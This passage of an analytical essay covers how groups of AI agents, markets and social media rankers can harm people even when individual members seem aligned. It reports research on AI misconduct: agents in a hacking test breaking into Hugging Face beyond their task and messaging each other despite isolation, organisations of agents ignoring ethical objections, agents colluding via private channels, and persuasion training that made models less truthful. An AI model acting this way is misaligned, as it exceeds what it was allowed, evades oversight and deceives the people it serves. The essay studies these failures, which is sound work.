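P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own leaning towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with each other.

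Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, like the voters in the brick town. When 45 of the 50 support B, it chooses A 6% of the time. A group that starts evenly split tends to drift towards A until nearly 99% support it. But if fewer than about 40% support A at the start, the group tends to settle with about 96% supporting B, and random changes of mind will rarely dislodge it. Conformity can improve on the members' own judgment or reverse it, depending on where the group begins. If the leaning h were above about 0.27, the group would always end up favouring A, wherever it started.

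Real models behaved in both ways. Agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but when about 45 of the 50 started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. Groups running on the same model always ended up choosing "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it at first, and groups running on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on the gender question. According to the formula, groups could get stuck on the side they didn't favour for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. In tests of a sample of these predictions, groups started with 95% of agents on the less favoured side, and the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that switched.

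A temporary push can also have a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, then removed them. The group had changed sides by then and didn't change back. On renewable energy, even 225 agents that never changed their view had no lasting effect. For some opinions, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

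This experiment uses "aligned" in a weak sense. An agent counts as aligned if it supports the opinion its model leans towards, and a group of agents that prefer cats but end up supporting dogs hasn't harmed anyone. The agents also couldn't exchange arguments, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to a minimum, so a group that could discuss the question might do better. However, De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models follow the majority more closely.

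An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents with real tools may also follow each other's example. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they had been exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

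The remark gives two reasons, so we can't tell from it what the agent would have done if its peers had held back, and about 500 agents didn't join in. But it shows why a very low rate of misbehaviour may not be low enough in a large group. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of starting something it shouldn't, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them does, which gives the others an example to follow.

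### Dividing up the work

Agents in a company do different jobs and rarely vote on one question, which creates another way for a group to behave worse than its members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to organisations of several agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

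Ten of the twelve tasks were consultancy jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its market presence and profit margins. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goals through discriminatory lending, which cost it a $335 million settlement. The organisation had managers, specialists and interns, who emailed each other and produced a proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its own proposal. Another AI model then scored each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

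With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business and much worse on ethics. On an ethics scale from 1 to 7, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents were more likely to refuse a job, which earned a perfect ethics score, but 2.27 points remained with refusals excluded. In the task about increasing painkiller sales, for example, single agents scored 5.16 and organisations 3.42. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organisations also rated the single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations.

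The other two tasks involved writing software, and the researchers could score the results without a judge. In one, the agents built a system to recommend news articles and get as many views as possible. In the data they used, false stories tended to attract more views. Single agents usually combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Organisations mostly left the safeguards out, and their systems recommended more misinformation. In the other task, the agents had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The organisations found most of the cheapest policies, and those policies also missed the most sepsis cases.

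Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. A manager split each task into parts, and an agent given one part, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, thought only about that part. If the manager's instructions didn't mention ethics, the agent usually didn't consider it. Some agents with broader roles did object by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents who hadn't objected. In the software teams, an agent asked to approve a colleague's work often ran the existing tests and approved it. One approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

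The researchers tried 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents and different reporting lines, and the gap did not depend strongly on size or structure. Adding more review didn't close the gap either.

Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. This table shows how far the organisations scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

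| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap almost disappeared, which is good news for people who want to align individual systems first. In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 both alone and in an organisation, but the gap stayed the same. An older Claude model, Sonnet 4, had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models had no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

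Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that you can't assume a group is aligned because its members are. Their results support this, since the same model can behave well alone and badly in an organisation. The results also show that the members' training can make a large difference to the group.

### Cooperating at somebody else's expense

The ten farmers lose because their delegates can't cooperate. Sometimes delegates cooperate all too well, and the people who lose are their customers.

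Suppose only two kilns are left in the brick town, and each uses software that sets its price every day to make its owner as much money as possible. If both charge £70 a lot, builders buy 30 lots a day between them. Bricks still cost £40 a lot to make, so each kiln earns £450 a day. One kiln could charge £69, take all the customers and earn £899 that day, which is £449 more. But if its rival then drops its price to £40 for two days, the first kiln loses £900 in profit. Software that has learned this will leave the price at £70. The two programs can keep the price there without agreeing to or exchanging messages, and each is doing what its owner wants.

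In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues showed that simple learning programs could discover this kind of strategy by trial and error. In their simulated market, the programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. They answered a price cut with a price war and then gradually raised prices again.

Language models seem able to do something similar. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents divided up products among themselves or reduced competition in other ways without being told to. The paper stresses that this happened because each agent was good at pursuing its goal, not because any was misaligned. This kind of behaviour is awkward for competition law, which usually looks for an agreement between firms.

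Whether such a group is misaligned depends on whose interests you count. Compared with competition at £40 a lot, the kiln owners gain £900 a day and the builders lose £1,365. But the kilns make half as many bricks, so the residents suffer £600 less damage from smoke. The net gain to the town rises from £630 to £765, though a smoke tax would raise it to £820 without letting the kiln owners overcharge anyone. So better cooperation among AI delegates would help the farmers and hurt the builders. Anyone who wants to make AI systems better at reaching agreements needs to consider the people those agreements leave out.

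*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would collude against the rest of their team if they had the chance. The agents scheduled hospital patients, arranged meetings or divided up work on a software project, and had instructions to get the best result for the whole team. In the main experiment, two agents on each team also got a private channel, but nobody suggested that they use it to gain an advantage. The researchers tried this with 19 models and measured both whether the pair talked as if they were colluding and whether they actually did better at the others' expense.

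The private channel affected the models' conversations much more clearly than their actions. An AI judge rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points. The pair's average advantage over the rest of the team rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. Eleven of the 19 models gave the pair some extra advantage, about as many as expected by chance.

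Even the effect on talk may be less sinister than it sounds. Nakamura and colleagues give one message as an example of unprompted collusion in which an agent says which task it has chosen and suggests that the two of them avoid duplicating work, which most managers would welcome. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

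The researchers then ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times instead of 10, because it had shown a large effect. This time the pair gained a measurable advantage, though the researchers warn that choosing a model in this way makes the result exploratory. When they told the pair to maximise its own reward, the judge's rating rose by at least a point for 15 of the 19 models, compared with 2 without that instruction. So on the present evidence, a private channel is much more worrying when agents already have a reason to misuse it.

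Some positions on a team also make collusion easier. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. Reading the private messages and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

### What winning teaches

Each of these experiments kept the same models throughout. In a real market, companies would keep the AI systems that won customers and retrain or drop the rest, so competition could change what the members are like. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) imitated this process with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

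The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on only the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people would say about each version. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

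Training made the models more persuasive. After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model about 57.5% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the models also became less honest. In one example, the trained model's output describes a watch case as silicone, a material the product description doesn't mention. In another, a news article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the model's post gives the number as 80.

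Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The most striking increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The exception was Llama, whose social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training, so winning an audience doesn't always require more disinformation.

The paper's summary makes the sales result look worse than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

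The simulated customers chose between the pitches without seeing the product description, so they couldn't punish a lie. A real customer who receives a plastic case can send it back and leave a bad review. The experiment is therefore most informative about claims that an audience can't easily check, such as a death toll in a distant city. It also shows that alignment at the start doesn't guarantee alignment later. A company could start with an honest sales model, repeatedly train it on whatever sells, and end up with a less honest one without anyone deciding that it should lie.

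### Were the members aligned to begin with?

Großmann goes further than Shen and colleagues, arguing that alignment does not compose at all, so people have to establish it again at every level. For example, the ten farmers might agree to limit their pumping, and so might the farmers in nine other villages. The villages could still drain a river they all share, because each agreement covers only one village's water. Großmann thinks the problem reappears when groups of AI systems deal with people and institutions.

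He also points out a weakness in the group experiments he reviews, including those of De Marzo, Shen, Nakamura and their colleagues. The experiments use different meanings of "aligned", and none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on ethics when working alone than in an organisation, but its scores alone weren't perfect. El and Zou's models were also producing some falsehoods before any training.

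This is compatible with Christiano's view that disasters involving many AI systems come from faults in the individual systems. An agent that stops emailing a colleague because the colleague raised an ethical concern is behaving badly, whatever the rest of the organisation does. The fault didn't show up when the model worked alone, because it had no colleagues to ignore. The results for Opus 4.5 fit this explanation in two of the three settings.

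To find out, researchers could test each role separately by putting a single agent in the position of the manager, the web searcher or the reviewer and sending it scripted messages from imaginary colleagues. If the agent ignored a warning or approved a plan it should have questioned, the fault would lie with that agent, and better training might fix it. If every agent did all one could reasonably expect in its role and the organisation still produced a harmful proposal, the fault would lie in how the organisation divided the work.

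The example of the farmers' delegates doesn't have this weakness, because it stipulates that they are perfectly faithful. It proves that a group can harm the people its members serve even if every member is aligned with its own principal. It doesn't show how often this will happen, which depends on how often AI systems working for different people are in such a position and whether they can make agreements that hold.

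## What experiments on social media feeds show

A social media company can rewrite its ranking algorithm, but its users, who are mostly people, choose whom to follow and what to share. Anyone who wants a platform to do less harm therefore needs to know how much of the harm comes from the algorithm and how much from the network of people. Researchers have studied this by changing the feeds of thousands of real users and by building small platforms whose users are language models.

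### How a disliked post comes first

An engagement ranker favours the posts that a user is most likely to interact with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted the probability of ten kinds of action, including retweeting a post, replying to it, watching a video in it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The algorithm ranked posts in the feed by a weighted sum of these probabilities.

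The sum leaves out whether the user is glad to have seen the post. Suppose three posts compete for the top of a feed in the brick town, and the formula counts a like as 0.5, a retweet as 1 and a reply as 27. The last column shows the percentage of readers who say they want to see posts like this one, minus the percentage who say they don't.

| Post | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score | Yes minus no |
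|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to mend a chimney | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.134 | +60 |
| A neighbour's new puppy | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.245 | +40 |
| Anyone who wants filters is an idiot | 3% | 2% | 4% | 1.115 | −50 |

The insult ranks first, with more than four times the score of the puppy post, even though many of the replies are from people telling its author he is wrong. The chimney guide, which readers value most, ranks last.

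An engineer can cut the weight on replies from 27 to 2 in a few minutes. The puppy post then scores 0.120, the insult 0.115 and the chimney guide 0.084, so the insult is no longer first but still ranks above the guide. Changing the weight doesn't stop 4% of readers from replying to insults or remove the author's desire to write one.

### Do feeds match what people say they value?

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) compared X's feeds with the values of the people reading them. They had a language model judge how strongly each post expressed each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. In their main experiment, 250 American users moved sliders to show which values they wanted more or less of, and software reordered posts from their own feeds to match. In an earlier, smaller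 experiment with 141 people, the researchers ranked feeds by one value at a time.

In the feeds as X ranked them, the strongest values were pleasure and novelty. On a measure that gives more weight to posts near the top, values that concern oneself scored 4.14 on average and values that concern other people scored 1.55. The 47 users who could move all 19 sliders tended to ask for more posts about the welfare of others. The order they asked for was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A correlation of 0.06 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 53% of pairs of posts, compared with 50% if the posts were shuffled.

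The mismatch is clear, but the ranking algorithm may not have caused it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had no unranked feed for comparison, so pleasure and novelty may be prominent because people like posting jokes and surprises. All the posts also came from X's "For You" feed, so the algorithm may have chosen them fairly well and then put them in an order users wouldn't have chosen. Users found it hard to recognise their own preferences in the adjusted feeds. Those who had changed one slider could tell their feed from X's in 72.6% of trials, and those who had changed several could do so in 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

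Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with an unranked one. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that the algorithm would have shown first, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which set each came from. Since the newest tweets reflect the user's choice of accounts, a difference between the sets shows what the algorithm adds to that choice.

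Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily differ from one another), or by 0.75 among political tweets alone. They were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17.

Overall, users still liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. This evidence supports calling Twitter's ranking misaligned with its users on politics, but calling the whole feed misaligned would be an overstatement.

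These results point to the ranking layer as a cause. They may understate its influence, because users had found some of the accounts they followed through the algorithm, and the people writing the tweets had years to learn what it rewards. On the other hand, the ratings record how people felt just after reading a tweet, and those feelings may not last.

One finding by Milli and colleagues suggests that users' own preferences may contribute to one-sided feeds. When they reordered the tweets by what each user wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. There were only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so there may have been few friendly tweets from opponents to replace the ones that were dropped.

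### Turning the algorithm off

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing engagement ranking from Facebook and Instagram makes people less hostile. Working with Meta, which owns both, they gave consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months during the 2020 US election.

People used both platforms much less, and the blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* reports a 21% drop in time spent on Facebook. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

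Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party and its supporters. Two companion trials had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The other reduced what people saw from those who agreed with them, and it didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* In all three trials, the estimated effect on affective polarization was below 0.03 standard deviations.

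A newest-first feed changes many things at once, so the trial's result does not necessarily mean that the hostility comes from people and that ranking matters little. Less abuse might have made users warmer towards their opponents while more posts from untrustworthy sources made them colder, and the trial would have measured only the net effect.

### Moving the hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's algorithm running and changed only where hostile political posts appeared. They used a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, so they didn't need X's help. They used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed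 at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, whose feeds were unchanged for the first three days. In an experiment with 727 of them, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who saw 91% fewer of these posts than the control group did. In a parallel experiment with the other 529, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which increased exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

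Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100 respectively. The effects on emotions had faded by the final survey.

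Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.11 degrees with reversing about three years' growth in partisan hostility. That is impressive for a week, though it also means hostility had been growing by less than a degree a year. The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. A 23% increase in hostile posts also had as large an effect as a 91% cut, which is odd. Perhaps a few attacks are enough to worsen someone's mood, or perhaps one of the estimates is off by chance.

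A company would want to know whether reranking its feed this way reduces use. The 2024 version of the study reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but accounts of the published version differ from this. ScienceBlog reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes a slight fall in use. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, still found the main effect, and its data page reports a two-point shift in affective polarization, with no detectable difference between the parties.

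The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is the best evidence that changing the ranking layer can reduce hostility. It isn't evidence that X's ranking created the hostility, because everyone in the study used a ranked feed and people had written the posts. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker may therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

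### Turning the algorithm on

Most people in trials that turn ranking off have already used a ranked feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also included people who hadn't. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a newest-first feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of these feeds for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already had.

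The effects below are in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative accounts among those followed | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

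Switching from a newest-first feed to the algorithmic feed moved people's views to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the newest-first feed. Switching the algorithm off didn't move views back.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. Compared with the newest-first feed, the algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news outlets. It also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who began using it started to follow conservative activists. To exclude the effect of ranking, the researchers compared what people's newest-first feeds would have contained after the seven weeks. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm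 than in those of people who had never switched.

The algorithm changes the network, which then keeps delivering what the algorithm used to deliver. De Marzo's groups of AI agents similarly kept an opinion after the stubborn agents that had pushed them into it were gone. If the same thing happens on Facebook, turning off its ranking in 2020 could have left attitudes unchanged even if the ranking had helped form them.

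The explanation could be wrong. People who had deliberately chosen a newest-first feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey didn't measure, and may be easier to sway. Only 1,206 of the participants had started on that feed, and the data on which accounts they followed cover fewer than half of them. The findings also come from one platform during one summer, under an owner with strong political opinions.

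Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't account for the Facebook trial finding no effect on affective polarization, because switching the algorithm on had no effect on that on X either. These null results seem to clash with what Milli and Piccardi found. The most likely reason is that the change was small. Political posts made up 50% of the algorithm's feed and 47% of the newest-first one, so switching between them only slightly changes how much politics a user sees. The browser extension, by contrast, removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts. Milli's users also gave their reactions tweet by tweet, and such small reactions may wear off before a survey weeks later.

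Leaving a platform altogether does seem to have an effect. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 trial in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized. Deactivating removes the ranking, the network and the habit of scrolling together, so the trial doesn't show which mattered. But removing only the ranking had no measurable effect, so the network is an obvious candidate.

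### A platform full of simulated people

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform, because no company will let researchers rebuild a real one to see what the network does by itself. The simulation's 500 users were copies of a language model, each playing a character with the age, income, religion and politics of a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. The researchers ran the simulation five times.

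The characters sorted themselves by party, and about 92% of follows stayed within the same political group. The top tenth of characters had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan characters had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and 0.01 in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, from how people share posts and follow the accounts they discover through them. Their basic platform doesn't quite support this, because it ranked posts in a simple way. It showed each user ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and among strangers' posts it favoured those that already had many reposts.

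A variation on the experiment that is closer to what they describe showed the strangers' newest posts instead, and attention became much more equal. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and close to 1 when one user has nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Sorting by party didn't improve. In this simulation, then, echo chambers come from the network, while much of the concentration of attention comes from ranking posts by popularity.

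The researchers tried five other changes, all more drastic than a real company would accept. Showing people more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because the characters ignored them. Hiding follower counts or biographies also did little. Favouring posts with signs of empathy and reasoning, a form of bridging-based ranking, reduced same-party follows from about 92% to 87% and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but it concentrated attention slightly more.

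A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. If characters who only post, repost and follow end up in echo chambers, then echo chambers can form without a sophisticated algorithm. A simulation can also test changes that no company would try on its customers. It can't show that people behave like the characters. A language model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than nearly all real Republicans, who also follow sports teams and relatives with different politics. The characters also can't get bored and leave. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, which is some reassurance that the results don't depend on one model, but they were trained on much the same kind of text.

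Larooij and Törnberg say that such simulations are hard to validate and that their results are a starting point. One result already looks doubtful. In their simulation, newest-first feeds strengthened the link between extreme politics and influence, but in Milli's study of the real Twitter, tweets in the newest-first feed were less partisan than those the algorithm chose. The two measures differ, but anyone using the simulation to choose a feed might choose badly.

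Researchers can check simulations against studies of real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) had 13,835 simulated users react to real posts from X, and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. A comparable study of real people tested another of the three methods, adding more news, and found results in the same direction. This supports using simulations to choose which ideas to test, but not yet to predict how a network will grow, since the check covered reactions to news over only 20 steps.

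### Why changing one feed isn't changing the platform

The field experiments change what some users see while the rest of the platform stays the same. Milli and colleagues point out that this design misses "general equilibrium" effects, which arise when a ranking algorithm changes what people choose to post.

Suppose a creator can write angry posts or calm ones. Under engagement ranking, an angry post reaches 3,000 people and a calm one reaches 1,000. If everyone had a newest-first feed, either would reach 1,500. If researchers move 1% of users to newest-first, an angry post reaches 2,985 people and a calm one 1,005, so the creator keeps writing angry posts. People in the trial see posts in a different order, but those posts were still written to do well under engagement ranking. If the whole platform switched, angry posts would lose their advantage and the creator might stop writing them.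 A trial on 1% of users can't detect that change in what creators write, however long or carefully researchers run it.

A platform-wide change could also do less good than a trial suggests. Newest-first feeds reward frequent posting, so creators might start posting every hour. A ranker that demotes insults gives people who write them a reason to find insults it doesn't recognise.

Trials can also miss effects that pass between users. Someone who sees fewer hostile posts will probably repost fewer. Their friends then see fewer too, and some of those friends may be in the control group. Researchers measure only the difference between the two groups, which shrinks when the treatment helps both.

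The length of a trial also matters. In the earlier example, provocative accounts' share of all followers rose from 10% to 84% in under four years. After 13 weeks, about the length of the Facebook trial, it would be 12.5%, which a researcher could easily mistake for no change.

To measure these effects, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen communities that have few links to one another, and leave it changed for a year or more. Creators in those communities would then have a reason to write differently, and their followers would have time to gradually move to other accounts. Outside researchers would need the company's help, because a browser extension reaches only the people who install it.

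## How a market or platform could be aligned, and to what

Suppose a social media company ran that trial, changing the ranking for whole communities and waiting a year. People in those communities might argue less, read less news and spend more time on the site. The company couldn't say whether the change had made the platform better aligned until somebody decided how much each of those outcomes mattered.

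### Why "what people want" doesn't settle it

The obvious way to decide what a platform should be aligned to is to ask its users. Suppose a club of five people shares a feed that can put friends, news or hobbies first. Three members rank friends first, then news, then hobbies. The other two rank news first, then hobbies, then friends. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, news wins with seven points, ahead of friends with six and hobbies with two.

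Then someone points out that hobbies is nobody's favourite and takes it off the ballot. Friends now beats news by three votes to two. The winner has changed even though no one has changed their mind about friends or news. Voting on one pair of options at a time avoids this problem, but it can produce a cycle in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

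Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings has some trouble of this kind when there are three or more options. No method can meet all four of the following conditions. The method must always give the group a consistent ranking, whatever the members think. If everyone prefers friends to news, the group must too. The group's ranking of friends and news must depend only on how the members rank those two. And no member can be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

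Groups can still make sensible choices in many cases. If the options lie along a line, such as higher and lower taxes, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats all the others. Arrow's theorem applies only to rules based on rankings. A rule that also counted how strongly people feel could do more, but someone would have to decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's. Measuring strength of feeling in money gives rich people more say, and asking people to rate their own feelings invites exaggeration.

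The goal of aligning a feed with its users doesn't specify who votes, on which options or by what rule. Even a single user's preferences may not give a clear target, since people often click on posts they say they don't want to see.

### Richer descriptions of what people value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) blame part of the problem on thin descriptions of what people want. They propose aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, because an operator's goals may conflict with other people's.

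Their main example is a recommender system. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender records this only as engagement, the company's managers look at daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each successive figure leaves out more of what the user wanted. If the user starts scrolling compulsively and feels lonelier, all three figures may go up.

Economists and AI researchers often model people by their preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that a list of preferences can show that someone put a career before relationships, but not whether the reason was ambition or social pressure. It also omits the reasons people give each other. Two groups that disagree about free speech then look as if they just like different flavours of ice cream, although they could argue and perhaps change each other's minds.

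Written instructions have a different weakness. Suppose an AI system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing might help them learn, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which matters more. And when organisers ask the public to write down values for an AI system, people often contribute political slogans.

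Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from fads, addictions and outside pressure, and record how values support one another. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. In one existing method, an AI interviewer asks people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, and doesn't record whether they are for or against abortion.

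This could make Arrow's problem easier in practice. His theorem takes people's rankings as given, whereas people who exchange reasons may end up with rankings that are easier to combine. But some of the agreement may come from changing the question. Two people who both want the chatbot to be kind may still disagree about what the girl should do and what the law should allow.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues would include love and responsibility and exclude passing fads. A user who enjoys celebrity gossip may resent software that classifies it as a fad, so this way of filtering values is less neutral than a grammar.

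A better description also doesn't change anyone's incentives. An executive may know that users want connection and still rank posts for revenue because the company earns its money from advertising. Hayek would add that thin signals such as prices are useful because people can act on them without knowing the reasons behind them. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

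Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively help people flourish, but they worry about paternalism. They distinguish between guidance that a user has agreed to and goals that someone else sets for the user. For example, a user could ask a feed to hide arguments after ten at night, even if the user would click on them at eleven. Such guidance respects the user's judgment but doesn't protect anyone else, because a user may choose a feed full of insults about the neighbours.

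### Charging for harm

People can sometimes agree to reduce a particular harm without agreeing on what makes a good life. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax activities that harm outsiders. The tax on bricks was one such corrective tax.

As another example, suppose farmers in a valley use fertiliser, some of which washes into a river and kills fish. When the farmers have bought Q loads, they will pay up to £(100 − Q) for another load. A load costs £20 to make and does £30 of harm to people who fish downstream. Competition keeps the price at £20, so the farmers buy until 100 − Q = 20, which gives 80 loads. With the harm included, each load costs £50, so the best quantity is where 100 − Q = 50, which gives 50 loads.

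The last 30 loads cost more than they are worth. The gap is nothing at the 50th load and grows steadily to £30 at the 80th, so the total loss is

½ × 30 × 30 = £450

A tax of £30 a load raises the price to £50. The farmers then buy 50 loads, and the loss disappears.

| | Effect of the tax |
|---|---|
| Farmers | −£1,950 |
| People who fish | +£900 |
| Tax revenue | +£1,500 |
| Total | +£450 |

Adding up gains and losses treats a pound the same whoever gains or loses it, and that is itself a choice of target. The people who fish still suffer £1,500 of harm from the remaining 50 loads. The government could give them the £1,500 of revenue, return it to the farmers or build a road. The valley gains £450 in each case (as long as the road is worth what it costs), but the people in it may care a great deal which the government chooses.

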